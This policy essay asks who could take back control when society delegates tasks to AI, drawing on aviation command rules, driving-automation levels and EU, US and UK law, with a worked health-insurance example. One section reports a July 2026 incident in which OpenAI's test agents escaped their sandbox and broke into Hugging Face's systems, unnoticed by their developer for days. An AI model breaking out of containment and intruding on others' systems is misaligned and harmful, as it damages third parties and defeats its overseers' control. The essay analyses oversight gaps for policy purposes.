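# Who Would Take Back Control? The Missing Fallback Operator for Society-Wide Delegation to AI

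## What a fallback operator is

A fallback operator is a person or body, designated in advance, who resumes control of a task when the automation doing it fails or has to stop. The best-known example is the pilot in command of an aircraft, who has the authority and the duty to take back the controls, even though an autopilot may fly most of the journey. Companies, public bodies and households now hand many tasks to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, but nobody holds a comparable position for these tasks as a whole. Aviation law has developed the pilot's role over decades, so it is a good place to start.

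### The pilot in command

Section 1.1 of Title 14 in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its federal regulations, defines the pilot in command as the person who has final authority and responsibility for the operation and safety of the flight, has been designated as such before or during the flight, and holds the right rating for the aircraft. Section 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, lets the pilot break any of the general operating rules when an emergency in flight requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency demands. The pilot must then send a written report if the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, asks for one.

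The international rule is much the same. Under the *Rules of the Air* of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, the airline designates the pilot in command (in private flying, the owner does), and that pilot has final authority over the aircraft while in command. The pilot may depart from the rules where safety makes it absolutely necessary. The pilot is responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a captain who lets a copilot or an autopilot fly is still responsible for the flight.

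These rules contain four conditions that a fallback operator has to meet: authority, situational awareness, ability and duty.

Authority is the right to decide and to have the decision stand. For example, a captain who finds smoke in the cabin can leave the assigned altitude at once and explain later.

Situational awareness means knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in and what will happen next. ICAO requires pilots to build some of this awareness before take-off by studying the weather and fuel needs and planning an alternative in case the flight cannot finish as planned. If the autopilot then disconnects over the sea, the captain already knows which airport to turn towards.

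Ability is the skill to do the task by hand. A US type rating covers a specific make and basic model of aircraft, so a captain with thousands of hours on one airliner may still lack the rating to command another.

Duty is the obligation to act. An off-duty captain in a passenger seat has the ability to fly and, seeing an engine on fire, perhaps some awareness, but has no duty to handle the emergency. *Who's the Boss*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), a US pilots' group, pairs duty with authority, comparing the pilot's powers to those of ship captains in the days of sail and adding that heavy responsibility comes with them.

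Timing matters as well. The operator names the pilot in command before the flight, so when an alarm sounds nobody has to work out whose problem it is. (The US definition also allows a designation in mid-flight.)

### When command is shared, or contested

An airline captain shares responsibility for a flight with an aircraft dispatcher on the ground. In a legal interpretation of the airline rules, the FAA (2010) explained that both are responsible for planning the flight and for delaying or releasing it. The dispatcher then follows the flight's progress, passes on safety information, and cancels or re-plans the flight if either of them judges that it cannot continue as planned. In an emergency, the dispatcher must notify the captain, find out what the captain has decided, and record it. The dispatcher may declare an emergency alone only when contact with the captain is impossible. The captain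 is the fallback operator, and the dispatcher is a kind of backup to the captain, under a condition that both know beforehand.

Authority and ability do not always match, even in the cockpit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives an airline captain full authority over the other crew members in flight, including over duties for which the captain holds no certificate.

Things go badly when two sources give conflicting commands and there is no shared rule for which to follow. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both planes carried TCAS, a device that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates instructions so that one climbs while the other descends.

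The German accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from the recorders in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The air traffic controller in Zurich, who was responsible for that airspace, noticed the conflict late and at 21:34:49 instructed the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued a "climb" instruction in the Tupolev and a "descend" instruction in the Boeing. The Boeing's captain descended. In the Tupolev, a copilot pointed out that the device was calling for a climb, and the pilot in command answered "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Both aircraft descended and collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

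Investigators concluded that each crew had followed the procedures it had learned, according to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*. The Tupolev's manual ranked the controller above TCAS, while the Boeing operator's manual followed US guidance that ranked TCAS first. The BFU traced the contradiction through the manufacturer's guide and the national rules to ICAO's regulations, which it found "incomplete and partially contradictory".

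All four conditions existed on the night of the accident, but in different people. The Zurich controller had the authority and the duty to keep the aircraft apart, but little awareness. He was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart to handle a late arrival at another airport, while maintenance had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephone lines. A controller at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe had the awareness, because a conflict warning had appeared on his display. He tried to call Zurich three times but could not get through. He could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate first with the Zurich controller, whom he could not reach. In the Tupolev, the copilot who read the device correctly had no assigned function on the flight.

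Even the formal designation of who was in command was inconsistent. The airline's papers named the man in the Tupolev's left seat as pilot in command, while the Russian aviation ministry's papers named the instructor on his right. The BFU considered the instructor to be in command. It did not list the discrepancy among the causes, so this case is probably more useful as an example of unclear designation than as an explanation of the collision.

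In January 2001, before the Überlingen accident, two Japan Air Lines jets came very close to colliding after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS. The last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Japan did not send its recommendations to ICAO until a few weeks after Überlingen.

The remedy was to give the alert precedence over the controller. In March 2003 ICAO's Council adopted amendments that stressed following TCAS and never manoeuvring against it, and they took effect that November. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, pilots must now follow the alert even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would jeopardise the aircraft. Once an aircraft leaves its clearance to follow an alert, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. After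 the pilot reports the alert, the controller may not try to change the flight path until the pilot reports being clear of the conflict. The controller becomes responsible again on acknowledging the crew's report that they have returned, or are returning, to their clearance.

Two features of this rule carry over to AI. First, for those few seconds a machine's instructions take precedence over a human controller's, which conflicts with the idea that a fallback operator is the human who overrules the automation. Second, ICAO specified who yields to whom, and until when, without putting one commander over both aircraft.

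### The same idea on the road

Car engineers have their own version of the role. J3016, a standard from the engineering standards body SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). SAE (2021) defines the levels by the role the design expects of the human, the automation and the rest of the vehicle, regardless of what each does in practice. A driver who stops watching the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. ICAO makes a similar point about a pilot who is not touching the controls.

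At Level 3, the automation does all the driving under limited conditions, such as dense motorway traffic, and a human must take over when those conditions end. J3016 calls this human the "fallback-ready user". According to the CCAM Taxonomy's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), part of an EU-funded glossary of driving automation, the standard requires this user to be properly qualified, able to operate the vehicle, and receptive both to the system's requests to intervene and to evident failures. A user who takes over becomes the driver.

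A Level 3 user meets the four conditions less fully than the pilot does. The role explicitly requires the ability to drive and carries a duty to take over, and the user gains authority by becoming the driver. Awareness is the weakest condition because the automation also monitors the road. The user only has to notice a request to take over or an obvious fault, and then has to work out what is happening on the road.

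At Level 4 the standard no longer assumes that a person is ready to take over, and the vehicle must reach a safe state without help. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) compares the driving levels with the way engineers hand decisions to AI inside computer systems. It attributes the difference between Levels 3 and 4 to who owns the fallback, and little of it to driving skill. This distinction is useful for any automated task, and it is why driverless-car law has to settle who is responsible when the driver's seat is empty.

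### Delegation without a cockpit

Society-wide delegation is the sum of separate decisions by companies, public bodies and households to let AI systems carry out tasks. The most important systems here are AI agents, which can take actions such as making payments or running software, as well as answer questions. A retailer might let an agent reorder stock, a council might let one sort benefit claims, and a family might let one pay the bills. The owner of each decision could in principle name a person to take the task back, but no one directs or owns the whole. Society-wide delegation differs from an aircraft in three ways.

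Unlike an aircraft, where whoever holds the controls controls the whole machine, AI is not a single system. Some companies (the developers) build the models and offer them to others, and many organisations (the using companies) run them inside their own software. A manager at a retailer can switch off only that retailer's agent. But if many using companies rely on one developer's model, one fault can hit all of them at the same time, which is called a common failure. Each company might have a competent person ready to take over its own task, and there could still be no one in a position to deal with the fault they share.

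Chains of AI agents have no common boundary either. Around Lake Constance the airspace sectors do not follow the national borders, and Germany had delegated the sky over Überlingen to Zurich by a bilateral arrangement. The controllers on both sides knew whose sector it was, even on a night when much else failed. An automated car's boundary is its operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, types of road) that the automation can handle. Reaching the edge of that domain triggers a handover to the user or a safe stop. When the retailer's agent places an order with a supplier's agent, which pays through a bank's agent, it is much harder to say where one fallback operator's area ends and the next begins, and there is no agreed limit that would trigger a handover across the whole chain.

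The last difference is that society-wide delegation has no moment of departure. Before a flight, the law requires the operator to designate the pilot and the pilot to study the weather. For driverless fleets, J3016 describes a "dispatching entity" that can check each vehicle's readiness before putting it into service. Society-wide delegation builds up one contract and one software update at a time, and at no point does someone have to ask who is in command before it can go ahead.

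A fallback operator for society-wide delegation may still be possible, but it might look more like air traffic management than a single captain. Thousands of pilots and controllers each have a defined area of responsibility, and rules determine which instructions take precedence when they conflict. That arrangement exists because people drew the sectors, assigned the responsibilities and, after the Überlingen collision, ranked the commands.

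### Stopping and resuming

Stopping an AI system is switching it off, and resuming is continuing its task by other means. A pilot in command who disconnects the autopilot in flight does both at once, because they must then fly the aircraft themselves.

J3016 makes use of a car's ability to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes the standard's definition of a "minimal risk condition" as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. If a Level 3 user goes too long without responding to a request to intervene, the vehicle can bring itself to a controlled stop in its path. But a stopped car is not necessarily safe. The same paper cites an argument by Stolte and colleagues that a minimal risk condition does not count as a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold.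 A car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway may well be an example.

When an automated vehicle stops before its passengers have arrived, someone has to get it moving again. *Automated vehicles* (2026) examines the remote intervention operator, whose job is partly to do this from another location.

Most discussion of taking back control from AI is about stopping it. A kill switch is the technical means, or the legal power, to shut an AI system down quickly, and some bills would give officials that power. But if the council shuts down the agent that sorts benefit claims, the claims will keep arriving. Someone has to know which ones the agent had already decided and why, and enough people must still be able to assess claims by hand. Resuming the work therefore takes all four conditions, in enough people to carry the workload, while stopping the agent takes authority, a working switch and enough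 awareness to know when to use it.

Stopping an AI system is sometimes more urgent than resuming its work. In a loss of control, where human oversight no longer constrains an autonomous AI system, leaving some work undone may do little harm compared with letting the danger continue. Even then, an official who knows that nobody can take over the work has a strong reason to hesitate before shutting the system down. The less work a society can resume, the more harm each shutdown does and the less credible the threat of one becomes.

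One way round this is to prepare the fallback in advance. *Defining AI-Native Systems* describes a design in which engineers deploy an optimised AI policy with a simpler, already verified fallback, so that the combination never does worse than the fallback would have. This should work where somebody can specify a simple, acceptable version of the task beforehand. For a car, pulling over is often enough. For the council's benefit claims, the simple version is probably a team of trained assessors, whom the council would have to keep paying while the agent did their work.

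## Who holds each part of the role today

Health insurance is a useful test of who could take a task back from AI, because each claim is either paid or refused and each decision depends on several companies. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, and AI agents read them, check them against each customer's policy, decide them and pay the approved ones. A software vendor built the agents on a large developer's model and supplies them to this insurer and several competitors. The developer runs the model in rented data centre space.

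Suppose the developer updates the model overnight, and by morning the agents are refusing valid claims for a group of heart drugs. Nothing crashes, and the agents still work at their usual speed and get most claims right. Someone has to notice the problem, stop the agents or restore the old model, and get the refused claims paid.

The table sets out how far each party meets the four conditions. The ability column separates stopping the agents from resuming the claims.

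| Party | Authority | Situational awareness | Ability | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Full over its own claims, none over the model | Late, through complaints and refusal rates | Can stop the agents; can resume about a tenth of the work | To pay valid claims |
| Software vendor | Over its software, for all its customers | Good on the agents, poor on each insurer's policies | Can stop or repair the agents; cannot resume claims | To its customers, by contract |
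| Developer | Over the model, for everyone who uses it | Some on the model, almost none on claims | Can stop or restore the model; cannot resume claims | To publish safety information and report severe incidents |
| Data centre operator | Over the building, power and network | None on claims | Can cut the power; cannot resume claims | To keep the machines running |
| Insurance regulator | Over the insurer, little over its suppliers | Weeks late | Can order the insurer to act; has no claims staff | To supervise the insurer |
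| National government | Depends on the country's AI law | Mostly what others report | May be able to order a stop; has no claims staff | No specific duty to step in |

The insurer can switch the agents off the same afternoon, and its staff can override their decisions, but it cannot make the developer restore the earlier model. It notices errors late because a wrong refusal looks like any other refusal, and a jump in refusals for one group of drugs is easy to miss among 10,000 decisions a day.

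The insurer can resume only as much work as its remaining assessors can handle. If each assessor can decide 40 claims a day, the insurer once needed 250 of them to decide 10,000 claims a day. If it has kept 25 for appeals and unusual cases, and they drop everything else, they can decide 1,000 a day, and 45,000 claims will be waiting after one working week. The insurer will therefore hesitate to switch off the agents over a fault that affects a few hundred claims a day, and it may be right to. It could send only the heart-drug claims to the assessors, provided somebody has worked out which claims the fault affects.

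The insurer's duty is the firmest of the six. Its policies oblige it to pay valid claims no matter who or what decides them, much as a captain is responsible for a flight while the copilot is at the controls. But the duty covers only the result. The insurer does not have to name a person who would take back the work of deciding claims, or keep that person's skills current.

The vendor has authority over its software and can withdraw or repair it for all its customers at once. It may also be the first to notice a pattern if several insurers complain in the same week. But it does not know the terms of each policy well, employs no assessors, and owes only what its contracts require.

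The developer can end the fault for everyone by restoring the previous model, so it has the widest authority over a common failure. But it handles text from thousands of businesses and may not know that an update has left heart patients without their medicine. If the vendor had instead downloaded an open-weight model, one that anyone can copy and run, the developer could not withdraw it. The developer's legal duties are mostly to publish safety information and report severe incidents, and none concerns insurance claims.

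The data centre operator sees power use, temperature and network traffic, all of which stay normal during this fault. It could cut the power, but that would stop everyone else's work on the same machines. Its contract requires it to keep the machines on, so stopping the agents without the developer's consent would probably be a breach.

The insurance regulator can investigate the insurer, fine it or order it to reopen the refused claims. It learns of problems from complaints and the insurer's periodic filings. In the US, a state regulator can also ask a court for control of an insurer, which is the closest any public body here comes to taking over. But the trigger is financial trouble, and whoever the court puts in charge would inherit the same agents and the same 25 assessors.

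Together, the companies could fix the fault. The insurer can find the wrongly refused claims, the developer can restore the model, and the assessors can deal with urgent claims first. But the insurer has to tell the vendor, and the vendor has to tell the developer, and often only a contract obliges them to do so. The vendor's other customers may not know to check for the fault. If they all switch off their agents on the same day, they will probably try to hire the same temporary assessors.

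The government's position depends on its AI law, and here the EU and the US differ a good deal.

### The EU: supervision from December 2027

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act come closer to the pilot's role than anything in the US state laws. They cover "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires the provider (here the vendor) to design the system so that people can oversee it while it runs. They must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Article 26 requires the company using the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and, if it may present a risk, suspend it and inform the provider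 and the authorities.

That covers authority and duty, and monitoring should bring some awareness. Ability is the weak point, because the overseer only has to be competent to oversee the system. An overseer who knows when to press the stop button could satisfy both Articles even if the insurer has nobody to decide claims the next morning.

These duties do not yet bind anyone. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the same new date. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the delayed obligations fall on both developers and users.

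Vendors and insurers therefore have until December 2027 to prepare, and the insurer in the example may never have to comply. In May 2026 the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that the high-risk category covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices in health insurance, but not AI that only manages claims. Under the guidelines, AI that evaluates a person's eligibility for essential public benefits, including healthcare, is high-risk when used by or on behalf of a public authority. This applies even if the system only flags healthcare applications for closer examination and a case handler makes the decision. So the same agents, refusing the same heart drugs, would probably need a human overseer at a public sickness fund but not at a private insurer.

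The data centre mostly falls outside the high-risk category too. In the draft's example, an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre is high-risk if a member state has identified the operator as a critical entity. The draft also advises taking account of any backup that could prevent the physical harm. A good backup might therefore help to take a system out of the category, which would remove the legal duty to have an overseer.

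All of this could change. The guidelines are a draft with no timetable for adoption, and even the final version will not be binding, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law about IT failures, comes closest to imposing a duty to resume. Since January 2025, it has required insurers and other financial firms to have continuity and recovery plans for critical functions, and exit plans for the outside IT services that support those functions. Paying claims is probably a critical function. But an insurer could plan to move its claims to another vendor's agents, which might run on the same developer's model.

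The Commission also has powers over the developer. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ask the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer does not comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most powerful models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

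These powers let the Commission take a model off the EU market, though the steps suit an investigation better than an emergency. If the Commission used them against the developer in the example, every insurer whose agents run on that model would have to go back to handling claims itself, and the Commission would have no duty to help.

### The US: duties to report

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, and the main duties come from three states. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), its main requirements are that developers publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing a new model, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery.

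New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027 and follow the same pattern with a shorter, 72-hour deadline. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that in Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. The report goes to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement or public safety authority within 24 hours.

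Unlike the other two states, Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An audit could reveal that a developer has no workable plan for incidents, but the auditor checks compliance and does not run anything.

The fault at the insurer would almost certainly not trigger any of these laws. All three apply to developers of the largest models, so the insurer and the vendor have no duties under them. The laws also focus on catastrophic risk, which, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, they all define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve certain causes, such as help with making weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or a model evading control. Refusing to pay for heart drugs could hurt many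 people without involving any of these causes.

Even when a developer reports an incident, the companies using its model may not hear about it. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, so an insurer that relied on the model could not use such a request to find out what had gone wrong. It also could not sue under the New York or Illinois laws, which only each state's attorney general can enforce, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Davis Wright Tremaine puts the maximum penalties in those two states at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

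None of the three laws lets an official order a shutdown. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the Illinois agency's job as administering the reporting system, issuing guidance and preparing annual reports. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a weaker proposal, amendments that would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the law Newsom signed left out the kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act and California's proposals of November 2026 would go further, but they are not law.

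Officials have other powers that can take a model offline. US export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model unavailable for 18 days in June 2026, according to *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware). But Congress did not write those controls to shut down AI models.

The UK has no general AI statute and relies mainly on its existing sector regulators.

China's generative AI rules, in force since 2023, require providers to stop unlawful output and report it, and let officials suspend a service.

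The US state laws mainly create duties to publish and report, while Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act create duties to supervise AI systems and, in some cases, stop them. None of these AI laws obliges anyone to take over the system's task. One reason may be that the AI Act rests on what the Commission's draft guidelines call a "product safety-oriented legal framework". Withdrawing an unsafe product such as a toaster usually ends the danger and leaves little work undone, but after withdrawing an AI agent that handles 10,000 claims a day, somebody else has to process those claims.

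### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf said in Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, but accounts differ on the day. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or later. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection at about Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Perhaps a warning arrived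 at the weekend and nobody acted on it until Monday, but that is a guess.

Hugging Face also contained the intrusion without help from OpenAI, which did not yet know that its agents were involved. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's own investigation. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the break-in had affected its data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. It announced this the next day, about a week after the intrusion had ended.

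Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement by 16 July. Reuters, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the agency was the FBI and that Hugging Face called it before OpenAI got in touch about its agents' role. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

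California's reporting law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the hack. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. According to KQED, the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

OpenAI, the developer in the table's terms, had authority over the agents and the ability to stop them, but it lacked awareness. The table lists the developer as having some awareness of its model, and even that seems too high after this incident. OpenAI was running these agents in its own tests, yet it took a week longer than the victim to understand what had happened.

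Hugging Face had the awareness but had authority only over its own systems. It could remove the agents from those systems but could not switch them off, and it did not know whose they were. The Karlsruhe controller in the Überlingen collision was in a similar position, except that he knew whom to call.

The incident tests only part of the table. Nobody depended on the agents' work, so nobody had to resume it, and no vendor or sector regulator was involved. It is little evidence of how an insurer would cope with a backlog of claims.

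Faster reporting alone would not have helped much. Suppose the incident had qualified under a law like Illinois's, and the 72 hours had started on 20 July, when OpenAI found the evidence. The report would have been due on 23 July, ten days after the intrusion ended and two days after OpenAI's public statement.

In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* notes that OpenAI had opposed the state's first attempt at such a law. The monitoring requirement is the more useful part, because a developer must notice an incident before it can report or stop it.

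## The case for making companies take over what they delegate

One view is that companies should keep the fallback role, so whoever hands a task to AI should take it back when the AI fails and should name in advance the person who will do it. The July break-in is fair evidence for this view, because Hugging Face, the company closest to the damage, noticed it before OpenAI did and cleared its own systems without help.

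The first reason to make companies take over what they delegate is that they know things an outsider could not learn quickly. The insurer in the earlier example knows which policies cover which heart drugs, which refusals could put a customer in hospital, and which of its former assessors now work in another department.

The insurer also keeps the savings. Suppose its 250 assessors cost £10 million a year, and the agents let it manage with 25, at £1 million. If a rule made it keep 75, its yearly saving, before the cost of the agents, would fall from £9 million to £7 million. It would probably still use the agents, but it would be paying for a risk it had been leaving to its customers. If the rule wiped out the saving, that would be a fair sign that the delegation had always cost more than it seemed to.

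The insurer is also easy to hold to account, because customers can sue it and a regulator can fine it. It already has authority over its claims and a duty to pay the valid ones, whereas a public operator would need new laws, staff and powers. But the insurer doesn't have enough people who can do the work, or a named person responsible for ensuring that it has them.

People who accept this argument can still disagree about whether the duty to take over belongs to the company that uses the automation or the company that supplies it.

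### A named person in the using company

The UK's Senior Managers Regime already requires financial firms to name responsible individuals. It grew out of the 2008 banking crisis. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that top bankers had escaped accountability by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. The regime has covered banks since 2016, insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) run it.

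The regulators list the senior functions, such as chief executive, chief risk officer and head of operations, and a firm must get their approval before anyone takes one up. The firm writes a statement of responsibilities for each holder. Larger firms also map how the statements fit together, which should reveal any area that nobody is responsible for. Larger firms must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information the job requires.

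Each senior manager then has a duty of responsibility. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager personally. The regulator has to show that the manager did not take the steps that someone in the position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016. The regulator can fine managers, suspend them or ban them from the industry. A separate criminal offence covers reckless decisions that cause a bank to fail.

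The British bank TSB shows how this works when a supplier is involved. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company, Sabis, had built and was to run. The platform broke down, many customers could not get at their money, and TSB did not return to normal until December. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly, including getting enough assurance that Sabis and its subcontractors were ready.

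So a named person can be held accountable for a failure in someone else's software. But Abarca was fined five years after the breakdown, for poor preparation. The rules had not required him to have people standing by who could run the bank another way.

Official evaluations of the regime are favourable. In 2019 the FCA reviewed the banks and found that senior managers took their accountability seriously and understood what it meant in their jobs. It was less impressed below that level, because firms often could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation, the great majority of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. Both reviews relied mainly on what firms and managers told their own regulators, and neither had a comparable group of unregulated banks. They are decent evidence that the regime clarified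 who answers for what, but weak evidence that it prevented failures. The government also thinks the regime costs too much, and in July 2025 the Treasury proposed halving its administrative burden.

How the regime applies to AI is unsettled. In 2022 the regulators asked whether to create a senior function specifically for AI, and most respondents thought the existing functions were enough. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises the April 2026 replies to Parliament in which the FCA pointed back to its 2024 *AI Update*, a paper on how existing rules, including the Senior Managers Regime, cover firms' use of AI.

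Members of Parliament wanted more. The Treasury Committee (2025) questioned officials from the FCA and the Bank of England in October 2025, and in January 2026 it published a report criticising both. Firms and others had told the committee that the FCA's approach was "reactive" and gave them little practical clarity, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026). The committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as a question of accountability and "the level of assurance" a manager must have. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* adds that the guidance should cover how well managers need to understand AI. The industry is wary of new standards, which Linklaters' *FCA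 set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* notes would overlap with the regime's already extensive rules.

The missing guidance matters for the insurer, whose head of operations did not know that the developer would change the model overnight. Reasonable steps might have meant a contract that forbids unannounced updates, a test of each new version on a thousand old claims, or just a weekly look at refusal rates. Hardly anyone could take the job if the FCA expected managers to understand the model itself, but the duty would mean very little if a reassuring letter from the vendor were enough. The TSB case suggests a standard in between, under which managers have to test what suppliers tell them, including about the suppliers' own suppliers.

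It may also be unfair to hold a manager responsible for a model that only the developer can change. The manager could become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who absorbs the blame for a system they did not control.

### Proving it with a 72-hour drill

Naming someone on a form does not show that they could do the job. A proposal from the AI safety field would therefore require each institution to prove in drills that it can run for 72 hours without its AI, under stress and within agreed limits on errors.

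In the proposal's example, a chemical plant lists in advance what could signal a real AI emergency, such as corrupted sensor data, control actions that start to swing back and forth, or an operator's sense that something is wrong. Control-room operators may then declare an emergency themselves, without waiting for a specialist team, and the shift supervisor decides how long the AI stays off. The plant measures how long people take to stabilize the process by hand (one suggested target is 30 minutes), how many errors they make, and what share of the staff have ever taken part in a drill. When the AI returns, it only gives advice at first, while people keep running the plant and compare its suggestions with their own decisions.

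These steps cover all four conditions, and the drill tests ability directly, which the Senior Managers Regime does not do and Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will not do. But the proposal so far rests almost entirely on argument. Its main illustration is an invented exercise in which a team expects to steady a distillation column within half an hour but takes much longer, partly because a junior operator has never run it without the optimiser. A plant could plausibly fail the test this way, but the example doesn't show how many would.

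Much also depends on what counts as running. If the insurer switches off its agents for three working days, 30,000 claims arrive, its 25 assessors decide 3,000, and 27,000 are left waiting. The insurer fails badly if the standard is normal service. Suppose instead that the standard is a same-day decision on urgent claims, and that 600 of the 10,000 daily claims are urgent. The assessors can decide 1,000 a day, so the insurer passes, provided that somebody can pick out the urgent claims without the agents. This second standard seems more sensible for most businesses, but it assumes that the agents will be back on the fourth day to clear the queue. An insurer that had lost confidence in the model itself might have to work without the agents for weeks, and a 72-hour drill would not have prepared it for that.

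UK financial regulators already require something similar. Since March 2022, banks and insurers have had to identify their important services, set the longest tolerable disruption to each, and test whether they could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. The regulators do not require a test with the AI switched off, but they could add one without new legislation. The Senior Managers Regime already identifies who would be accountable for the result.

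### Making the supplier take over

A company that uses an AI system is a poor choice of fallback operator when it cannot do the task itself. The same problem arises with passengers in driverless taxis, who may be eight years old, drunk or blind. Lawmakers regulating automated cars and drones have therefore shifted the duty to take over towards the companies that supply or run the machines.

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* is the most elaborate attempt. It requires every self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal when it drives itself. The entity must be competent, of good repute and adequately funded, and it must be named in a public register. The Act deals separately with cars that need a qualified person on board and cars that do not.

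In the first kind, that person is the "user-in-charge", who sits in a position to control the car but is not driving it. The user is not liable for how the car drives while the automation is in control. When the car needs to hand over, it issues a "transition demand" and must keep driving safely for a set period, after which the user is responsible for the driving like any other driver. If the user doesn't respond, the car must still deal safely with the situation, and the user is not liable for an offence caused by the car's failure to do so.

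In December 2025, the Department for Transport set out what this might mean in a call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*. The user must hold a licence, be awake and sober, and stay in the driving seat, but may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches itself off when a demand arrives. The Act does not fix the length of the transition period. The department points to a UN regulation on automated lane keeping, which gives the driver at least 10 seconds.

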